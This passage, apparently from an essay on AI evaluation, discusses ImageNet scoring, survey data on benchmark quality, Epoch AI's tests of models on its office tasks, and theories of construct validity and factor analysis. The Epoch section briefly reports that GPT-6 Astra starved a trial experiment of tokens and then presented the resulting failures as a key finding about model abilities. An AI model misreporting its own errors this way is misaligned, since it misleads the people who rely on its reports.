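and it will appear to be wrong about one picture in ten.

The organisers dealt with this by allowing five guesses, a rule called top-5 scoring, so that a model could name both the dog and the street. The rule also lets a model score perfectly on the schnauzer picture with four absurd guesses, as long as the other one matches the label. The famous error rate of 3.57% means that the official label was missing from all five guesses for 3.57% of the pictures. It does not measure how often the model's first guess was right, which is what most people would understand by accuracy.

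Model rankings are much the same whether the scoring rule allows one guess, five guesses or several correct labels, but the gaps between models are less stable. When researchers scored the models against all the labels that experts considered suitable for each picture, the gains of one model over another shrank. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at predicting which of several reasonable labels the benchmark's makers had picked.

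Freiesleben and Zezulka finally narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, which is that models with better ImageNet scores also tend to be better at other image classification, and hence that the field was making real progress. The 3.57% error rate of 2015's best system can't be assumed to hold for pictures in general.

### When a ranking carries over

A simple model helps to explain why the order survived when the scores did not. Suppose each system f has a single underlying quality q(f), and each benchmark B turns quality into a score by its own rule g:

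score of f on B = g_B(q(f)),

where more quality always gives a higher score. A harder benchmark has a different g. It can lower every score by 12 points or squeeze the gaps, but it can't swap two systems. The tester doesn't need to know how hard the new pictures are to predict which system will win on them, whereas she would need to know it to predict the scores.

When performance depends on two qualities, a benchmark and a job can rank the same systems differently. Suppose system A scores 90 for solving well-defined problems and 60 for judgement, while system B scores 80 and 75. If problem-solving counts for 80% of the benchmark score, A leads 84 to 79. If it counts for only 30% of performance in the job, B leads 76.5 to 69. Both rankings are correct for their own weights, so no single ranking is right for both the benchmark and the job.

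The ImageNet systems probably came close to the simple case. All were image classifiers built for the same goal and trained on the same pictures. The gaps between their scores were also large, since the error rate fell nearly eightfold in five years.

Rankings are more robust than scores only when the differences between systems are large compared with the noise. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used survey data to predict outcomes for a group of American 15-year-olds, including their school grades. All the models did badly. When researchers redrew the test set at random from the same data, the top-ranked model for grades changed more than half the time.

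A ranking also provides less information, because it doesn't show how often a system is wrong. A hospital that wants software to sort X-rays needs to know how many the software will get wrong, and even the top-ranked software may make too many errors.

### The mistake that made machine learning

Moritz Hardt has emphasized the distinction between scores and rankings the most. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase Quanta Magazine quotes in its introduction to an interview with him. He thinks benchmarks are badly broken but have driven progress, and the ImageNet findings help explain how he can hold both views.

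He and Salaudeen argue that stable rankings are enough to justify using a benchmark such as ImageNet to track engineering progress. An engineer choosing between two training methods needs to know which one works better. If the better method usually scores higher on the benchmark, engineers will usually keep the better method and build on it. Over several years, those choices add up to much better systems, even if every published error rate was wrong.

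This argument seems right as a defence of ImageNet. It supports using benchmarks to choose between methods, but it doesn't support a company quoting a score as the success rate its customers should expect. It also depends on evidence that rankings carry over, which took many people about a decade to collect for ImageNet.

The argument is harder to apply to language models because their training data differs. ImageNet came with a standard training set as well as a test set, so when one method beat another, the data could not be the reason. Companies that make language models each choose their own data and mostly keep it secret. If one model beats another, its maker may have a better method or may just have bought more text. Or the training data may have closely resembled the benchmark, in which case the lead could vanish on other tasks.

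Repeating the ImageNot experiment would mean using OpenAI's methods to train a model on Anthropic's data, and vice versa, which no outsider can do. Researchers can retrain small open models this way, but they would have to assume the results hold for much larger ones. The ImageNot experiment gave the clearest evidence that progress on ImageNet came from better methods, so that kind of evidence is largely unavailable for the leading language models.

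A buyer may not care why a model is ahead, which is reasonable as long as it stays ahead on her tasks. She would need to check whether finished models keep their order from one test to another, as image classifiers did. Outsiders can check this, though it takes some effort.

### How often benchmark makers check

*Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), gives some idea of how often they do. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers picked the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

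The reviewers then answered the same questions about each paper: what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what the tasks were, how the makers scored them and what they concluded. GSM8K, for instance, is a well-known set of school word problems much like the 500 in the arithmetic example. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the reference answer.

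Some of the counts bear directly on the conditions for extrapolation and conceptualization:

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chooses at least some items by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing results | 16.0% |
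| Gives any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

About 157 papers (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar, and about 288 did not, although this comparison is the most basic evidence for extrapolation. More than two thirds of all the papers lacked a comparison with a more realistic setting, which a buyer would want to see.

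Most papers define what their benchmark measures, so missing definitions are less of a problem than complaints about the field suggest. But Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, often because they covered something people disagree about, such as "harmlessness". Two benchmarks for harmlessness might therefore rank the same models differently without either being badly made.

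The choice of items can also limit how far a score generalizes. At least 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that happened to be easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles problems with large, awkward numbers, which are harder for language models.

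The percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect. Whether a task counts as "real-world" is evidently a matter of opinion. The screening model also made mistakes, so some eligible papers are presumably missing. The review counts each paper once, so a benchmark that every company quotes has the same weight as one that nobody has used since it was published. Because the review covers conference papers, it may also omit tests that companies build for themselves.

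A missing comparison doesn't mean that a benchmark is bad. Most of the evidence about ImageNet came from people who had not built it, and much of it came after the error rate had already fallen to 3.57%. But researchers had years to study ImageNet while it was still in use. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled within months, and by the time anyone tested whether they carried over to other programming, the field might well have moved on to another benchmark.

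### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Several recent benchmarks try to resemble real work more closely by using tasks from paid jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review three of them: GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. They expect systems with better scores to be more useful, but they find the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Someone has already decided what needs doing and gathered the files, which is a good part of the work in many jobs.

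Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) criticised GDPval as a guide to when AI will do people's jobs, even though hundreds of experts had helped to build it. Around the same time, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do tasks from his own job, and it failed all of them.

In October 2026 the group repeated the exercise on a larger scale. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that each task has a rubric, a checklist of what Epoch AI would expect from an employee who did the task. A model's score is the share of items it meets, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

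The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as about two thirds of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier items. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning one into an experiment that somebody could run. A manager would also have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work.

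An error in one step can spoil the rest of the work. For example, GPT-6 Astra allowed other models too few tokens in a small trial experiment, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who received the report would have had to find the mistake before using any of it.

Epoch AI has since tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of six models reached the standard for employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.2's score of 174 on the index was a record when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported it in *The Epoch Brief*. So a model can lead the index and still fall short of what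 one small office expects from its staff.

The October results also allow a rough check on whether the index predicts which model does this work better. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index at the time, while Fable 5.1 was lower, at 166. The two did equally well on Epoch AI's own tasks, so the model that ranked higher on the index did not do this work better.

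However, one pair of models and 11 tasks provide limited evidence. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval around a tie would extend about 13 points in each direction. One model could therefore be noticeably better at this kind of work even if the two tied on the test.

The index may still be useful despite the tie. ImageNet's rankings held across systems with very different error rates, and a model that scored 100 on the index would very likely do worse at Epoch AI's work than either of these two. A ranking is least informative when the models' scores are close. Because the index combines many tests, two models can also get similar totals with quite different strengths.

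Companies also publish their own comparisons on benchmarks of professional work. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for Agents' Last Exam, which put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2. OpenAI also says that its model passed more than twice as many assignments on a legal benchmark. The Agents' Last Exam comparison is not quite even. GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2's covers only 113 because the other nine went to a fallback model. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings.

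Even a fair lead on those tests might not carry over to an office like Epoch AI's. Hong and colleagues found in October that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. A law firm that gives a model a detailed brief may need something quite different from it than Epoch AI does when it asks for a research plan. "Professional work" may therefore be too varied for a single ranking, and a firm choosing a model should test the options on some of its own tasks.

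The finding that no model met the employee standard also needs to be read with care, because Epoch AI drops a task from the test once AI can do it. It had already removed a basic charting task, since Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. A list maintained this way will always consist of tasks AI can't yet do, however much of the office's work AI has taken over. People at Epoch AI now use AI for much of their basic chart-making. They had little need to extrapolate before deciding to do so, because the test task was the work they wanted done.

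## What makes a test a measure of a capability

The arithmetic tester can run more tests to find out whether her model's success carries over to geometry or bookkeeping. But the results alone won't show that any of the tests measures mathematical reasoning, because she can't check the scores against an independent record of how well each model reasons. Every new measure has this problem at first, including some that scientists now trust.

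### How thermometers became trustworthy

To check a thermometer, one needs objects whose temperatures are already known, but finding those temperatures requires a thermometer. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) gives the example of mass. Scientists need a reliable way to measure mass before they can test a theory of it, but they need some theory of mass to tell whether their method is reliable.

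Early thermometers had no common scale, and in 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman used his own standard. The remedy was to find fixed points, which NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, defines as phenomena that always take place at the same temperature. The boiling point of water, which looked like a good candidate, is lower on a mountain, and water in a very smooth vessel can get hotter than usual before it boils. The Royal Society in London appointed a committee on the subject in 1776.

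Even good fixed points settle only part of the scale. Suppose an instrument maker fills three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, marks each one 0 at the freezing point and 100 at the boiling point, and divides the space between evenly. The NYU notes reproduce Chang's figures for how the readings then compare:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
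| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at both ends of the scale disagree everywhere in between. Finding out which liquid expands evenly as it warms would take a thermometer that already works. As Tal recounts, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people chose one as the standard. Another physicist, Percy Bridgman, wanted to define each quantity by the operation that measures it, which would make mercury temperature and alcohol temperature two different quantities. Applied to AI, Bridgman's proposal would make "reasoning" mean whatever a particular benchmark measures. That is a good reason to reject it, because no benchmark could then measure reasoning incorrectly.

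Chang answers that scientists can begin with a poor standard and use it to find a better one, a process he calls epistemic iteration. People first judged heat by touch. They accepted early thermometers because the liquid rose when things felt hotter, and later came to trust the instruments over their hands. Then they corrected the instruments, and in the mid-nineteenth century scientists settled on the expansion of air as their standard after testing in detail how reproducible the readings were with different fluids.

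The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains why this circularity is harmless. Each round of revision keeps most existing judgements and corrects some, and it succeeds if instruments and theories fit together better than before. The circularity would undermine measurement only if knowledge had to start without assumptions.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) drew a similar lesson long before Chang, comparing the thermometer with Alfred Binet's intelligence test. People first valued Binet's test because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement. There was more reason to trust the thermometer over its original standard, though, because physicists could explain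 why mercury expands with heat by a theory of moving molecules, and nobody had anything comparable for IQ.

### Fixed points for reasoning

The closest thing to a fixed point for reasoning would be a case that people can judge without a benchmark. For example, a mathematician who finds a new proof is reasoning, while a program that picks answers at random or looks up stored ones is not, even if its answers are correct. If a test scored the random program above the mathematician, people would conclude that the test was faulty.

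Testers can create some cases in which they already know whether a model has the capability. Someone testing arithmetic reasoning with 500 word problems could take a small open-weight model that is bad at word problems and train it on the answers. If it then scored 98%, she would know that a model can score high on her test with hardly any reasoning. Such a model is probably the closest the field will get to a known reference point, like the melting ice used to calibrate a thermometer.

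Comparing groups also helps. Cronbach and Meehl describe how two psychologists checked a scale for attitudes to the church by comparing the scores of church members with those of people who never went. Equal scores would have cast doubt on the scale. A perfect match between scores and attendance would also have been suspicious, because some people attend for reasons that have little to do with their attitude. A similar check in AI might compare a large model with a much smaller one from the same company. The large model should reason better, but it also answers more factual questions correctly, so a test of general knowledge would probably pass the same check as a test of reasoning.

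All of these cases lie near the ends of the scale. Two reasoning tests could both put the random program at the bottom and the mathematician at the top and still give different results for every model in between, as the three thermometers do between their fixed points. Nearly all the models people want to compare fall in that middle range. Some fixed points may also prove unreliable. Many people once took strong chess as a sure sign of reasoning, until programs achieved it by searching through millions of positions.

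It is unclear whether iteration will work here. Tal doubts that it can settle what questionnaires about well-being measure, partly because what should count as well-being depends on ethical judgements that vary with the situation. What counts as reasoning seems to depend less on such judgements. But iteration also requires people to compare and correct their instruments over a long period, and AI testers have done little of this so far. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, complains that the field makes little use of metrology, the science of measurement standards, and that its results mostly cannot be compared.

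### A place in a network

Cronbach and Meehl wrote for psychologists who wanted to measure constructs such as anxiety, which have no agreed measure. They proposed that making clear what something is means setting out the laws in which it occurs. They called a system of such laws a nomological network. The laws may connect observable quantities with one another, constructs with observable quantities, or constructs with one another. They can be statistical, such as "anxious people tend to sweat more under threat." At least some of them must involve observable quantities, or nobody could test the network.

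Their main example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) If the tester only wants to predict sweating, that figure is enough. If she says that X measures proneness to anxiety, she has to address other explanations. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might take failure badly.

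So she looks at other parts of the network. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety disorders have higher average scores than other groups. If X measured ambition, one would expect it to correlate with social class, career aims and values, but it has almost no correlation with them. Together these results make anxiety a much better explanation than ambition, though no single result would be enough. Cronbach and Meehl add that researchers adopt such a construct without ever proving it correct.

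A test can fail to match its construct, the capability it is meant to measure, in two ways. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out important parts of the construct, as a test of mathematical reasoning does if it contains only word problems. Construct-irrelevant influences are other things that affect the scores. Cronbach and Meehl describe a test of interpreting data on which scores depended heavily on how readily people answered "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the question. They also suggest watching people work, which can reveal that many errors on a supposed test of mathematics come from misreading the questions.

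A tester can sometimes set limits on how much irrelevant factors affect a test's scores. Squaring the correlation between two tests gives the share of variance (a measure of how much scores differ between test-takers) that they have in common. Suppose a new test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variance in the new test is irrelevant to creativity. If the new test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for inventiveness, then tentatively at least 0.60² = 36% is relevant. The share due to creativity would lie between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than calling the test "valid".

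### A cause of the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this whole approach. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if

1. the attribute exists, and
2. variations in the attribute cause variations in the test results.

A mercury thermometer measures temperature because temperature exists and differences in temperature make the mercury rise and fall. The causal link matters because an instrument's readings can correlate with something it doesn't measure. Tall people tend to be heavier, so readings on a bathroom scale correlate with height and with much of what height correlates with, such as shoe size. But the scale measures weight, and it should give different readings for two people of the same height if their weights differ.

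Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how an attribute affects test scores, whereas Cronbach and Meehl want them to study how it relates to other attributes. For the arithmetic test, this means studying how the model gets from the question to the answer, and whether anything properly called reasoning is involved. On their view, if there is no reasoning in a language model, no benchmark can measure it, even if the scores fit the expected pattern.

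The third main account is the argument-based one that Kane developed from the work of Samuel Messick. Critics find it too broad because it makes the consequences of using a test, including ethical ones, part of whether the test is valid, which makes it hard to say where measurement ends. They also object that it offers little help in working out what the construct is. For example, a tester can follow Kane's procedure to defend the claim that her model reasons, but she has to get her idea of reasoning from somewhere else. Kane accepts that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them.

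The three accounts conflict less than they seem to. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal account as a definition of validity, and Kane's as an account of how people can learn whether a test is valid. A tester could accept Borsboom's definition and still collect the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl recommend, because she has no other way to find out whether a test meets it.

### Reasoning as an example

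Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He thinks Borsboom's account demands too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute rather than just behave as reasoners do. He also thinks Kane's account gives too little guidance while people still disagree about what "reasoning" means when applied to a model.

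His advice is to draw the network before writing any test items. For reasoning he starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which many psychologists regard as the best-supported account of how human mental abilities relate to one another. It arranges them in three levels:

| Level | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| III | A general factor, *g* | Often interpreted as general intelligence |
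| II | Broad abilities | Reasoning, working memory, processing speed, visual processing, long-term retrieval |
| I | Narrow tasks | Continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism, planning several steps ahead |

Reasoning is defined partly by the tasks that measure it and partly by how it relates to other abilities. For example, people who reason well also tend to have good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The tendency of all the broad abilities to correlate with one another is represented by *g*.

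The tester then builds a benchmark for each task. For sequences, an item might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with 21 as the correct continuation. The items need to represent the task fairly, and two independently made benchmarks for the same task should give strongly correlated scores. If the scores will be used to predict practical performance, such as how well a model fills in tax forms, their correlation with that performance also needs checking.

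A weighted average of the task scores gives the reasoning score:

R = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + w₃T₃.

If the weights for sequences, syllogisms and planning are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a model that scores 90, 80 and 40 on them has a reasoning score of 36 + 32 + 8 = 76. Someone who tested only sequences and called the result "reasoning" would have reported 90.

Even after averaging more tasks, the tester still has to check whether reasoning scores relate to other scores, across many models, as the network predicts. In convergent analysis, she looks for expected correlations, such as the one between reasoning and working memory. In discriminant analysis, she checks that reasoning scores are not correlated with scores for abilities that are separate in the theory, such as emotional intelligence (Freiesleben's example). An unexpected correlation there may mean that something irrelevant, such as skill at reading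 long questions, is raising scores on both tests.

The discriminant check will be awkward to apply to language models because large, recent models tend to beat small, old ones at nearly everything. Scores for reasoning and emotional intelligence will therefore probably rise together even if the two abilities are unrelated. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing models of similar size and age, but will then have fewer models to compare. Factor models, which summarize many correlated scores by a few underlying quantities, have the same problem.

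### Does a network pin anything down?

Borsboom and colleagues raise a serious objection to defining constructs this way: few if any psychological terms have a network detailed enough to single them out. For example, reasoning fits the description "the ability that goes with working memory and doesn't go with emotional intelligence", but so might following complicated instructions or being good at puzzles.

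Freiesleben replies that this may be a fault of the sparse networks psychologists have used. Testing the same people on dozens of abilities is slow and expensive, whereas running another benchmark on the same language model is easy. With more connections, fewer abilities would fit the description.

This reply is only partly convincing, because adding tasks doesn't add models. A correlation between two abilities is calculated across models, and there may be only 30 suitable ones, whereas a psychologist can recruit another 500 students. If the correlation among those 30 models is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73, and more benchmarks won't narrow it. The usual formula for that interval also assumes the models are independent, but many of them come from the same few companies and were trained on much the same text.

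If two abilities occur together in every available model, correlations can't separate them, however many models there are. The tester would have to find a way to change one without the other. Cronbach and Meehl accepted a similar limit. They said that psychologists would be able to say what anxiety is when they knew all the laws involving it, and that until then its meaning would stay somewhat vague.

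Having several possible explanations for a score seems tolerable as long as people look for cases where those explanations predict different results. Someone who is merely good at puzzles should do worse than a good reasoner on a messy legal dispute. If the tester adds legal disputes to her network and the model handles them well, the puzzle explanation becomes less likely, though others remain.

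### Human abilities as a starting point

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how abilities are related in people, and they may be related differently in language models. Working memory is a likely difference. A person can keep only a handful of items in mind, which limits how complicated a problem she can solve in her head. A language model can consult the whole prompt at every step, so if memory limits its reasoning, it probably does so in some other way.

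Freiesleben acknowledges that the transfer is a substantial assumption. He makes it because people who read that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would for a person and expect related abilities. If the technical meaning starts from the human one, the claim is less likely to mislead them. He accepts that the network for language models may turn out to be different.

Results are harder to interpret when they conflict with the network. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, a combination that the theory of human cognition makes unlikely. Either the benchmarks are bad or the theory doesn't fit the models, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Cronbach and Meehl add that the experiment may have been badly designed.

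Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since AI researchers have only recently begun to validate them rigorously. That is sensible for now, but a researcher who always blames the benchmark will never discover that the human theory is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl require people who revise a network to test the new version on fresh data, so that they haven't simply fitted it to the results that contradicted the old one. The same rule should apply to anyone who replaces a benchmark because its results didn't suit the theory.

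Revising the network also changes what "reasoning" means, which undermines the reason for starting with the human theory. If reasoning in models turns out to have no connection with working memory, a newspaper reader who learns that a model "reasons at expert level" will draw some wrong conclusions about it. The history of temperature suggests that such a change need not do serious harm. Physicists revised the concept a great deal, but boiling water is still hotter than ice. How far the meaning of "reasoning" can change before it would be more honest to use a new word is partly a matter of judgement, and it depends on which of the usual expectations still hold.

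### Could the causes turn up after all?

A realist can answer Freiesleben by pointing to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a neural network's outputs. If researchers found the parts of a model that do its reasoning, a benchmark would have an attribute to measure, and Borsboom's conditions would no longer look too demanding. Freiesleben thinks the findings so far are too narrow, because they concern things like the location of Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge or how a model adds numbers, rather than reasoning in general.

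He also thinks that a network would remain useful if such causes did exist, because they would produce correlations. He treats a good fit between network and data as at least necessary for the network to be right. But causes produce correlations between scores only if the models differ in the ability. If every model in a comparison reasoned equally well, reasoning scores would correlate with nothing, even if the ability was real, just as height wouldn't predict anything in a group of people who were all 170 centimetres tall.

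A correlation across models describes how models differ from one another and doesn't show how any one of them gets its answers. The realist is right about this gap, but researchers can begin to meet her demand without a complete account of the model's insides. Cronbach and Meehl recommended experiments that change something about the test-taker or the test and check whether scores respond as the theory predicts, which provides evidence about causes. Scientists improved thermometers for a long time before they had a theory of what heat is. Similarly, it seems reasonable to talk about capabilities before interpretability succeeds, provided that nobody presents a coherent set of scores as proof of a mechanism.

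### Stating the theory first

A network relates abilities to one another and to tests, but it can leave out how an ability leads to a right or wrong answer on a particular question. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators also need to explain this, in a "theory of capability". They think everyone who reads a score as a capability already uses such a theory, usually without stating it.

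The usual one is very simple. It comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century:

observed score = true score + error.

If measurement errors average out to zero and don't depend on the test-taker's ability, then averaging over many items, as nearly all benchmarks do, gives a good estimate of the true score.

Jo and Wilson think the assumption is fairly reasonable for people and wrong for current AI systems, whose mistakes often depend systematically on wording, settings and context. They suggest adding a term for each:

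φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ.

Here φᵢ is the result on item i, θᵢ is the model's underlying score on that item, and εᵢ is the remaining random error. The other terms are shifts due to the wording x, the settings h (such as temperature), and the surrounding context c.

Benchmarks usually contain only one wording of each question, and the same few people tend to write all the questions. If their style lowers a model's score by five points on average, a longer test in the same style won't remove the error, just as it wouldn't remove the error caused by leaked answers. Rewording each question in several ways would help, if the new wordings are like those people would naturally use.

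Other theories give a score a different meaning. Item response theory accounts for the difficulty of each question, so two models with the same accuracy can have different abilities. A cognitive diagnostic model treats a capability as a list of separate skills. It needs a map of which skills each question requires, and whether the question requires all of them or any one of them. It also needs the probability that a system slips on a question it has the skills for, and the probability that it guesses right without them. The baker problem requires both multiplication and subtraction, while a problem that can be solved in two ways might require either of two skills.

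The choice of theory can matter a lot to a buyer. Suppose the arithmetic model's 50 failures are exactly the 50 problems with fractions. On the averaging theory, its capability is 90%. On the skills theory, the same answers mean it has mastered whole numbers but not fractions, so it should do very well on a shopkeeper's stock count and fail at a cook's recipes, a difference the averaging theory does not predict.

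Jo and Wilson tested four theories on seven small open-weight models, using several wordings of each question. Averaging and item response theory produced mostly the same rankings. But item response theory gave one model a higher estimated ability on the harder of two sets of questions, even though its accuracy was the same on both. Estimates of particular skills depended more on the evaluators' choices. One theory listed social reasoning among the skills for recommending films, so poor recommendations lowered the models' estimated social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson used a theory that added world knowledge to those skills, the estimates for social reasoning rose markedly, although the models' answers were identical.

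They also propose an "evaluation card" on which testers would record what a higher score is supposed to mean, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation the test averages over or holds fixed, and whether the conclusions would change under other plausible theories.

Some engineers will find this excessive because they use benchmarks as rules of thumb for choosing between methods, and accuracy is quick to compute and easy to explain. ImageNet showed that a score can serve that purpose without much theory behind it. Jo and Wilson don't object to that use, though they point out that it still relies on assumptions about which variation is noise. But a company that tells the public its model has improved at reasoning should explain to them what that means.

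A card would not make the stated theory true, and the film example shows how much a result can depend on a map that researchers drew themselves. When evaluators get different results under different theories, Jo and Wilson ask them to propose explanations, which then need further tests. Here, one could ask the same models plain factual questions about the films. If the models knew very little about them, a lack of world knowledge would be the more likely reason for the bad recommendations. If they knew the films well, the lower estimate of their social reasoning would be more plausible.

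## Estimating capabilities from many benchmark scores

Every benchmark has its own flaws, such as errors in its answer key. But if ten benchmarks depend on the same capability and have different flaws, a tester can try to estimate the capability from what the ten scores have in common. Psychologists have used statistical methods for this since the early twentieth century, and researchers now apply them to language models.

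### What three tests have in common

The simplest of these methods is the latent factor model, which treats a system's score on test i as

xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ.

Here f is the system's level of a hidden capability, called a factor. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on that capability, and the error eᵢ covers everything else, such as confusing wording or luck. Statisticians usually rescale the scores and the capability so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the systems tested. A loading of 0.9 then means the test correlates at 0.9 with the capability, so the capability accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance in the test's scores.

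Suppose three mathematics tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If their errors are unrelated, the tests correlate only because they share the capability, and each correlation is the product of two loadings:

- tests 1 and 2: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- tests 1 and 3: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- tests 2 and 3: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

In practice the tester sees only the correlations and calculates the loadings from them. The loading of test 1, for example, is √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9. If the capability exists, she can therefore tell which test measures it best without observing it directly.

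She can't tell from three tests whether a single capability explains the results, because almost any three positive correlations will yield three loadings. A fourth test lets her check. If there is a single capability and the fourth test correlates at 0.54 with test 1, its loading must be 0.6, so it should correlate at 0.48 with test 2 and 0.42 with test 3. If its correlation with test 3 is 0.65 instead, a single capability can't explain the results, and she needs a model with two or more factors.

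Two kinds of evidence help show whether a name such as "mathematical reasoning" fits a factor. Tests have convergent validity if they correlate strongly with other tests of the same capability, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with tests of different capabilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A system that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlated just as strongly with scores on history trivia, there would be little reason to think they reflected mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

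### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory applies a similar idea to single questions. It gives the probability that a system with ability θ will answer a question correctly as

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty, a is its discrimination and c is the chance of guessing right. Plotted against ability, this is an S-shaped curve. A harder question shifts the curve to the right, and a more discriminating one makes it steeper.

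If guessing can't produce a correct answer, c is 0, and a system whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. With a discrimination of 1, a system one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a system one unit below it succeeds 27% of the time. With a discrimination of 3, they succeed 95% and 5% of the time. The question with the higher discrimination separates these two systems much better, but it is useless for comparing two systems that are both far above its difficulty. On a multiple-choice question with five options, c is 0.2, and a system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 60% chance of success instead of 50%.

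These curves let testers compare systems that answered different sets of questions, as long as the sets overlap enough. They also help testers find bad questions. If strong systems fail a question more often than weak ones do, the answer key may be wrong.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data the standard methods were designed for. An AI evaluation may have 50 language models and 10,000 questions, while a school exam may have thousands of pupils and 40 questions.

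### Bigger models do better at almost everything

Unlike pupils, language models also differ in size (number of parameters) by a factor of a thousand, and larger models tend to score higher on most tests. Two tests can therefore correlate even if they have nothing in common except that size helps with both. In the same way, the children in a primary school who throw a ball furthest also tend to know the most words, because they are the oldest.

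Suppose scores in mathematics and in law each correlate at 0.8 with the logarithm of size, and at 0.70 with each other. The correlation that remains once size is held constant is

(0.70 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17.

Among language models of the same size, a good mathematics score would be only weak evidence of a good law score.

Kearns tried to deal with this using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025. His data covered 4,395 language models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. Scores on the subtasks correlated at 0.64 on average, and still at 0.48 after he removed the effect of model size.

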